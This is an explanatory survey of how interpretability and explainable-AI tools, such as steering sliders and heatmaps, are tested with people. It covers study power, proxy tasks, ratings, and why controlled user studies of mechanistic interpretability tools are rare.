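On AxBench, the best version scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on the smaller Gemma model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. Its replies on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the question. It also learned each concept from 72 examples, including replies written by a stronger model, and the prompted model didn't have that help. A tool couldn't offer this kind of slider immediately for a label someone just typed.

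With the best version of steering, the smaller Gemma model followed 68.7% of instructions about format, compared with 66.8% with prompting. The larger model followed only 71.9% with steering, compared with 85.7% with prompting. Combining the two raised the larger model's score to as much as 93.1%, which suggests that a tool offering both could be better than one offering either alone.

None of these three tests involved users. Language models or scripts scored the replies, and nobody had to choose a slider position or think of a request. People may write worse prompts than a language model does, but they can also read a reply and ask for a correction. The tests show what a well-used prompt can achieve, and a user study is needed to measure how close people come to that.

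### How many people would it take?

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the smallest differences that a study can detect with this power are roughly

- within-subjects, with n people: 2.8/√n standard deviations of people's changes between conditions;
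- between-subjects, with n people per group: 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations of their scores.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra distance needed for 80% of studies to pass that threshold. For 16 people who each try both conditions, the formula gives 0.70 and an exact calculation gives 0.75. For 40 people per group, both methods give about 0.63.

The two figures use different units. If people's scores under the two conditions correlate at 0.7, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations of the change in each person's score between conditions equals 0.58 standard deviations of the scores themselves. If independent readers rate texts out of 10 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the 16-person study could reliably detect a difference of about 1.2 points, and the 80-person study about 1.3.

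A study with 16 people is large enough to detect a big reduction in effort, like the one DimSteer's participants reported. But the difference between prompt sliders and activation sliders could easily be smaller. If the true difference were 0.4 points, a study of that size would have only about a 16% chance of detecting it. Any significant result would also exaggerate the difference, because only a measured difference of at least 0.8 points would count as significant. Detecting 0.4 points with 80% power would take about 120 people if each person used both kinds of slider, or about 390 per group if each person used only one.

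A small study that finds no significant difference between two tools is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good. Even if the 16 people's average scores were identical under both conditions, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.8 to 0.8 points, so the activation sliders could still be better or worse by almost a point out of ten. To support a claim that the tools are equivalent, researchers should decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of half a point, this would take at least 40 people, and more if the measured difference wasn't exactly zero.

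Another option is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". In *The Placebo Effect of AI in HCI*, some participants believed that an AI was adjusting the puzzles by reading their pulse and emotions through a webcam. Neither their expectations beforehand nor their ratings afterwards differed significantly from those of the group with no adjustment. For the expectations, the Bayes factor was 1.2 in favour of no difference, which is almost no evidence either way. For the ratings, it was about 6, which is moderate evidence of no difference.

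A study of sliders with 120 people would be practical. If each person revised five drafts with each type of slider, at about 3.2 minutes per draft, the writing would take 64 hours in total. That is far less than a trial of expert auditors would need, and many of the participants could be ordinary chatbot users.

### Does it matter where the benefit comes from?

A tool that saves people time is worth having whatever its slider controls, so a designer could argue that this effort is unnecessary. In *DynaVis*, seven people said that the widgets gave them a greater sense of control than typed requests did, and that benefit is real even though it came from the interface. For a company deciding whether to offer DimSteer in place of an ordinary chat box, a trial comparing the two is the right one.

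The source of the benefit affects what to build next. If prompt sliders work as well as activation sliders, designers can add prompt sliders to commercial chatbots without access to the activations, and can improve labels and response times instead of steering vectors. In that case, the original trial would no longer be evidence that interpretability research had helped anyone write.

When a tool displays what a chatbot has inferred about its user, it also matters to the user whether the reading comes from the model's internals. Users can't check a gauge that shows their inferred income as "low" the way a writer can check a draft's formality by reading it. A gauge driven by a word counter may be pleasant to use and often right about the user, yet wrong about what the chatbot has inferred.

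## Do simplified tasks and ratings tell us about real use?

A study can have the right comparison groups and still test people on something they would never do with the tool. For example, it might ask radiologists to guess what a model will say about an X-ray, when their job is to decide whether the patient is ill. Most of the experiments so far used proxy tasks, which are simplified stand-ins for the real job, or asked people for ratings. A few researchers have tested whether such results carry over to real use.

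### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels.

| Level | Who does what | Example for a tool that explains X-ray diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Radiologists diagnose patients with and without the tool |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, do a simplified task | Crowd workers use the tool to predict the model's diagnosis |
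| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formula gives a score | A program measures how far a heatmap overlaps with the tumour |

Automatic scores are informative about people only if displays that score higher help people more. Results from a simplified task apply to real use only if, for example, a display that helps crowd workers predict diagnoses also helps radiologists make them. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both links as open problems. They thought automatic scores were most appropriate when experiments on people had already validated the measure, but might also be useful when a method was immature or experiments on people would be unethical.

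### From automatic scores to people

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether automatic scores for these methods reflect how well they help people. The researchers showed 320 lay people photographs, each with a label and confidence score from the image classifier ResNet-34, and asked whether the label was right. The classifier had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly, and the researchers had subtly altered the rest to fool it.

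Some people saw only the label and confidence score. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that keep the network most confident. A placebo group saw heatmaps from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The last group saw three training pictures with the predicted label, chosen because their activations were closest to the photograph's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

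| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Placebo heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On everyday categories, none of the three kinds of heatmap helped significantly more than the others, even though some showed the classifier's reasoning and some didn't depend on it. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar pictures or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps than with nothing extra.

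Nguyen and colleagues then calculated three common automatic scores. Each compares a heatmap with a box a person drew around the object. The Pointing Game checks whether the map's strongest point is inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area the map and box share by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 squares and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The third counts a map as correct if the intersection over union is above 0.5.

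For Grad-CAM on everyday categories, the scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In every other case, correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures probably understate the true relationship. Only about two people judged each picture with each display, so accuracy on a single picture was mostly 0, 50 or 100%. Even a perfect score could not have tracked such noisy numbers closely. The analysis also left out pictures the network got wrong, where an explanation can help most.

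Still, there is good reason to expect these scores to fail, because a map scores higher for covering the object. A map of the husky classifier that correctly highlighted the snow would do badly on all three. Other automatic measures may do better, such as the program that Zimmermann and colleagues used to rate single units and checked against new participants. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022), which proposes further scores for heatmaps, recommends the same kind of test for all the metrics it discusses.

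### From a simplified task to a real decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the same experiment with a proxy task and a more realistic one. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its answers by showing four similar plates and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

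In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, another 65 people saw the AI's answer and explanation, then judged the meal themselves.

| Measure | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Judging the meal: similar plates | Judging the meal: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
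| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers in the proxy task preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who judged the meals in the decision task preferred explanations that showed ingredients. They also trusted the ingredient explanations more, even though these left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The proxy task didn't show that similar plates would help with this. Each person saw only three mistakes with each kind of explanation, so the 15-point gap is based on 195 answers per kind. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

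Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, so they favour explanations that take less thought. In the decision task, someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the answer. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for observing users, can change how they use a tool.

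The ratings did match performance on whether to give explanations at all, but not on which explanation to use. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than a further group who saw only its answers (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they also judged more meals correctly (74% against 68%).

### Professionals checking for fraud

Judging photographs of food for ten minutes is still quite different from real use. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) came closer by using three professional fraud analysts and real past orders from an online shop. They repeated an experiment from *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) with the same analysts. In the earlier experiment, the analysts became less accurate when they saw a model's risk score, and adding explanations recovered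 much of the loss.

In the earlier experiment, half the orders were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true rate of 15%, let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, and measured lost revenue as well as accuracy. A missed fraud cost three times the order's value, and a blocked legitimate order cost 0.8 times its value.

This time, the explanations did not help. Analysts lost 8.9% of possible revenue with the risk score alone and 9.7 to 11.6% with three kinds of feature attribution, though the differences were not significant. They took 51 seconds per order with the score alone and 58 to 67 seconds with explanations. Explanations that listed random features worked about as well as real ones. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision 27 to 36% of the time with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

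The result also depended on the measure. With the risk score, analysts blocked fewer honest orders but did not catch noticeably more fraud, so accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2% while losses did not fall significantly.

The experiment had only three participants, who went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could have affected the comparisons. The researchers also changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change removed the apparent benefit. The model was a random forest (a large set of decision trees), not a neural network. The experiment shows that a favourable result from a simplified version of a task can disappear when the setup changes, but it doesn't show that attributions never help professionals.

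### How ratings go wrong

People who rate a new display after one session may be rating how interesting they find it. Participants in *Neural Transparency* rated the personality chart about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they revised their prompts no more than people who didn't have it. Researchers would need to run later sessions to find out whether the enthusiasm lasts.

Participants may also want to please the experimenter. They can often tell which of two interfaces the researchers built, and criticising it in front of the researchers is awkward. Giving each person only one interface makes it harder to tell which one the researchers favour. A placebo display also helps.

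Ratings can also mislead because people can feel they understand something when they don't. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail. Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people rated their understanding lower once they had to apply it. Even an accurate explanation can have this effect, since people may read more into it than it contains, as an experiment with 200 people found in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023). A simple precaution is to ask people to rate their understanding after they have been tested on it.

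Ratings are still the right way to measure the experience of using a tool, such as how tiring or uncomfortable it is. If two tools lead to equally good work, the less tiring one is better.

Even effort ratings depend on the task. People who had to predict the food AI's answers found the ingredient lists more demanding than the similar plates, but someone who ignores a display will find it effortless. Researchers should collect effort ratings during realistic work and record whether people used the display.

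### People, task, time and model

Ecological validity is how closely a study's people, task and setting match those of real use. It can fail in at least four ways.

Study participants may know more or less than real users. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered pictures in their natural proportions. On everyday categories, people with heatmaps beat the network alone by 6 to 8 percentage points, but on dog breeds they did worse than the network. Most people can recognize everyday objects but can't name many dog breeds, so the result might be different for people who know breeds well.

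The task may contain the wrong mix of cases, which could lead a designer to drop a useful display. Showing people similar training pictures lowered their accuracy on the artificial mix of dog photographs, two thirds of which had wrong labels. In natural proportions, the same display gave the highest accuracy, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the network alone.

A short study may miss changes in how people use explanations. The fraud analysts took 67 seconds per order with the first kind of explanation they saw, but 56 seconds with the random features they saw near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations. A ten-minute session would have recorded only their early behaviour.

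The model tested may also differ from the ones people use. When the food AI was right, people were correct 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredients. When it was wrong, they were correct 63% and 48% of the time. If these rates stayed the same for a better AI, similar plates would give better results overall until the AI was right about 83% of the time, and ingredients would above that. The 83% figure is imprecise because the three-point difference could be due to chance, but a display that helps people catch mistakes is less useful when mistakes are rare.

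Studies of internals-based tools usually use small open-weight models and single sessions. TalkTuner, Steerable Chatbots, DimSteer and the personality chart all ran on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Participants in the personality chart study chatted for up to ten minutes, and Transformer Explainer's users had up to 45 minutes. These studies provide little evidence about daily use of such tools with a much more capable chatbot.

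### Four tasks for testing interpretability tools

In their review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues propose four tasks for testing whether people can understand and use an explanation.

| Task | What people do | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Read an explanation of the model's components, then predict its behaviour on new inputs | Accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it |
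| Identification | Study outputs that contain errors and name the cause | Accuracy and time, with and without the explanation |
| Intervention | Propose fixes for the model's errors | Share of errors fixed with the explanation minus share fixed without it |
| Agreement | Write their own explanations of the same component | Agreement with one another and with machine-written explanations |

Agreement needs a correction for luck. Cohen's kappa makes one with the formula

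κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people sort features into "about code" and "not about code" and agree on 80% of them, when chance alone would give 50%, κ is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Intervention tasks come closest to a developer's work, because a fix either works or doesn't, however convincing the explanation was. In the trial of sliders for CLIP, which used such a task, one participant corrected a prediction without having recognised the fault, so a successful repair doesn't prove understanding.

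Identification resembles an audit, except that people don't have to search for errors because they already know the outputs are wrong. Prediction is less like most jobs, although someone deciding whether to give a chatbot a task does need a rough idea of what it will do. The forced-choice test of single units is a narrower form of prediction. Agreement is the furthest from real use, since everyone might agree that a unit detects dog faces when it actually responds to fur.

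All four tasks involve understanding or repairing a model. None tests whether ordinary users get the letter or advice they wanted, which is the purpose of a steering slider. For steering vectors, Barez and colleagues recommend that a person check the vector by explaining what the examples behind it have in common and looking for confounding factors.

The review also warns that expertise can distort the results. An explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa.

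### Cheap tests as a first filter

Researchers can't run a realistic trial of every idea, and a simplified test can be useful even if it doesn't rank good tools correctly. Suppose 10 of 50 designs would help real users, and a simplified test passes 9 of those 10 and 12 of the other 40. That leaves 21 designs for realistic trials, of which 43% are useful, compared with 20% of the original 50. If the test results were unrelated to usefulness, 21 designs chosen this way would include only about four of the ten useful ones.

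The safest filters check for a property a tool needs to work. One test replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether its heatmaps change. If they don't, they can't be showing what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed this test, which makes it a candidate for a trial with people, but passing doesn't show that it would help them. Checking how much a heatmap overlaps with the object is a worse filter, because a map that correctly shows the network relying on a shortcut in the background should fail.

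Sometimes only a proxy is available because nobody can run the real test yet. For example, Barez and colleagues describe the auditing game with the reward-model chatbot as a stand-in for finding a hidden goal that arises naturally in a future model.

When a realistic task exists, using a proxy task instead can save little money. Buçinca and colleagues paid 200 people $2 each for the prediction task and 113 people $5 each for the decision task, a total of $400 and $565 respectively. Hiring professionals costs far more, which is a reason to test a realistic decision task on lay people first.

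Excluding methods because of how their maps look is riskier. After a pilot study, Nguyen and colleagues dropped Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because their maps looked too noisy to be useful. But in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, Gradient and Integrated Gradients were two of the three methods that helped people predict how a network would classify leaves.

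## Why are controlled studies of mechanistic interpretability tools so few?

Most papers on explaining AI don't test their explanations on people. Estimates of the share that do so range from under 1% to about a third. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, a broad field that includes mechanistic interpretability. Of these, 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested human evaluation. The researchers read those and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the total. Suh said in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's article *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* that the team had expected 30 or 40%.

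### What the keyword search missed

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. It is correct only if none of the other 18,001 papers, which Suh and colleagues didn't read, includes a human study. They read a paper only if a search found "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview" in its title or abstract. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. The first search also required a word such as "interpretability" within one word of "AI" or "machine learning", a pairing that many papers on mechanistic interpretability don't have. The abstract of PatchLens describes a controlled study with 61 people, yet neither search would find it.

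Some of the 128 may also have tested very little. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Suh and colleagues complain that many studies only asked participants whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation.

Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Other reviews suggest the error could be larger. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. The table also includes two earlier reviews that Suh and colleagues cite.

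| Papers reviewed | Number | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI papers in Scopus | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Explainability papers at three machine learning conferences | 617 | 11% |
| Papers from leading AI conferences | 300 | About 20% |
| Papers on explaining reinforcement learning | 25 | 32% |

These collections differ, so some of the variation is probably real. The language model also recorded only what papers claimed to have done. Its answers matched the researchers' on 22 of the 25 they checked. But *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%.

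Many of these studies couldn't show whether an explanation helped. Pičulin and colleagues report that most lacked things like a baseline, a placebo explanation or enough detail to reproduce them, and that they bore little resemblance to real use. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 170 of 206 peer-reviewed papers gave no reason for their number of participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that many studies leave out basic facts, such as how familiar participants were with AI.

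### No separate count for mechanistic interpretability

No review appears to have counted human studies of mechanistic interpretability tools separately. Moshkovitz and colleagues classified 19% of the papers they reviewed, or about 117, as mainly about mechanistic interpretability. About 68 of the reviewed papers included a user study, but they didn't report how many of those were mechanistic. The share of mechanistic papers with a user study could be anywhere from zero to more than half.

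Mechanistic papers rose from 18% of the explainability papers at NeurIPS 2023 to 30% at ICLR 2025, while the share with user studies stayed at 11%. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), which maps the field's tools, recorded each paper's technique, type of model, scale and available code, but not whether anyone had tested the tool with users.

The evidence that controlled studies of mechanistic interpretability tools are rare comes from researchers who looked for them. Lincroft and colleagues found that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability output concerns other methods, mostly ones that score the importance of inputs. For mechanistic methods, the closest thing they found for non-experts was an interactive article with fixed examples, which readers couldn't run on their own prompts. Labarta and colleagues searched for studies of how steering affects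 people and found only two.

### Publishing rewards new methods

Of the proposed causes, publishing incentives have the best evidence. In the review by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% of papers proposed a new method and 56% tested whether explanations were faithful to the model, which doesn't require participants. Between 9% and 11% of papers included user studies at each of the six conferences they examined. The share was about 19% at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% at ACL, a language conference, but those percentages seem to come from only 26 and 56 papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction.

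*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which includes user studies of its own, says that publishing culture discourages large studies of existing methods, especially studies in which the methods fail. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a paper can be accepted because its method is new, while reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering".

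This evidence is still indirect, because the counts include only papers that conferences published, not those they rejected. Published user studies could be just as rare if reviewers favored them but few researchers submitted them. Comparing acceptance rates for submissions with and without user studies would help show whether reviewers are the cause. If failed studies do tend to go unpublished, the published results will also make the tools look better than they are.

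Researchers' ignorance of the problem is a less likely cause. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected, 11 cited a well-known 2017 paper that criticised the lack of human testing. Six of those 11 included a human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the whole group. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that reading the criticism changed what researchers did.

### Experts are expensive, but ordinary users aren't

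There is good evidence that human evaluation takes a lot of expert time. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), people took an average of 2.2 hours per task to evaluate mechanistic interpretability research by rerunning its code and testing whether its findings generalised. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023), written by researchers who had run realistic user studies, also describes such studies as time-consuming.

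Using beginners in place of experts can change the results. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), beginners and experts rated the comprehensibility of explanations of two image models. For one model, beginners gave the explanations 4.08 out of 5, while experts gave them 3.75. For the other, the two groups' ratings differed by 0.65 points. The ratings don't show which group could use the explanations better, but a researcher who tested only beginners might conclude too easily that a tool was ready for experts.

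A shortage of experts can explain why nobody has run a large trial with human auditors, but not the lack of trials with chatbot users, who are easy to recruit. The DimSteer trial, for instance, needed only 16 people with prompting experience.

### When the researcher is the user

Many mechanistic tools are for researchers, who can try a tool themselves and may see no need for a controlled study. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a project and asked who the explanations were for, allowing more than one answer. Machine learning researchers and practitioners were named by 62%, experts in other fields by 50% and non-experts by 29%. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey is weak evidence about that field.

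How the same people checked explanations is more worrying. Forty-four per cent compared them with expert knowledge, and 12% ran a user study. Another 15% didn't check the explanations but assumed they were correct because they matched expectations, which a wrong explanation can also do. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment were potential users of the charts they examined, and they still explained away a suspicious spike. Intended users can more easily notice that a tool is awkward, but that doesn't help them tell how many faults it caused them to miss.

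### Access and speed

Most mechanistic methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies rarely share for their strongest models. Orgad and colleagues list this as a barrier to using the methods in practice. It limits which models outsiders can study, but many open models are available, and researchers don't need their own hardware to run them. PatchLens, for example, sends its calculations to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that runs large open models for research.

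Building something that participants can use is probably a bigger obstacle. In the workshop that preceded PatchLens, the philosophy students used the logit lens through a programming notebook. They could think of questions and write single prompts, but had to work through Python code to get answers. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to show the results. One student produced more graphs than they could look at. A trial with that notebook would have measured programming skill and patience as much as the value of seeing activations.

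Methods may change faster than researchers can test them, but the evidence for this is only circumstantial. The 34 people in the survey named 40 different explanation methods. Goodfire deprecated Ember within about 14 months of launching it, which would have left little time for a study built around it. But no one seems to have compared how long methods stay in use with how long studies take. Some results would also remain useful after a method was replaced. If people wrote better letters with a slider than with a prompt, designers would want to know that even after researchers found a better steering vector.

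Interviews could show which of these obstacles researchers run into. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes a study that interviews researchers for 15 to 30 minutes about their experience with mechanistic interpretability, including its "pain points". The university doesn't appear to have published any results. Such interviews could help researchers choose a task for an experiment on whether the tools improve research, though interviews can't measure that themselves.

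### Does every tool need a human study?

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability researchers to judge their work by the decisions it enables. They define a finding as actionable if it helps someone pursue a goal outside interpretability by leading them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. They give much more weight to a specific change to a model, with evidence that it works, than to a vague remark that a result "could inform safety research". They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and further training, not just with each other.

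This standard requires participants for some uses but not others.

| What the finding is for | What to measure | Does the test need people? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a model's output | Improvement over prompting or further training, and damage to other abilities | Often not |
| Helping someone decide whether to trust an output | That person's accuracy, speed and reliance on the model | Yes |
| Helping regulators or safety teams | Whether oversight becomes cheaper or more practical | Usually |

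Researchers can check some claims with causal tests, without participants. If they think they have found the part of a language model that compares two items when it sorts a list, they can alter that part and see whether the model swaps those two items and changes nothing else. If it does, they have good evidence about the mechanism, whether or not a layperson could follow it. Other systems have no human reader. Orgad and colleagues describe using signals from inside a model to predict its errors. Software could use these predictions to decide whether to return an answer or pass the question to another system, and engineers can evaluate that by measuring errors and costs.

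Others defend research on internals even when it has no immediate use. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, an interpretability researcher, who argues for curiosity-driven work because nobody knows yet which techniques will be useful. They accept his argument and ask only that researchers keep track of practical value. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods presented as helping people, but exempt work meant to advance the science of neural networks. Suh and colleagues also exempt scientific discoveries that experts can check directly, though they think such papers are a small minority.

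These exceptions are reasonable, but tests without participants also have weaknesses. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers and argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Automated evaluation can also depend indirectly on human judgement. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) calls human evaluation a bottleneck and instead tests whether an AI system can reproduce the explanations that researchers gave in six earlier studies. If one of those explanations was wrong, a system that found the right answer could lose marks.

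A causal test also cannot show that someone will know what to do with a correct explanation. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a developer who learns that "layers 7 and 9 interact together" but needs to fix a bug. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists questions about how people use model internals, including which interfaces would make auditing more efficient and how transparency could help users calibrate their trust. Researchers would need to observe auditors or users to answer either question.

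Automated monitors may need human studies too if they send their warnings to people. Suppose a monitor reads the activations in a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reviewers will receive 90 real cases and 9,999 false alarms. Engineers can measure those error rates without recruiting anyone, but they would have to test reviewers to find out whether seeing the activations behind each warning helps people pick out the 90 real cases.
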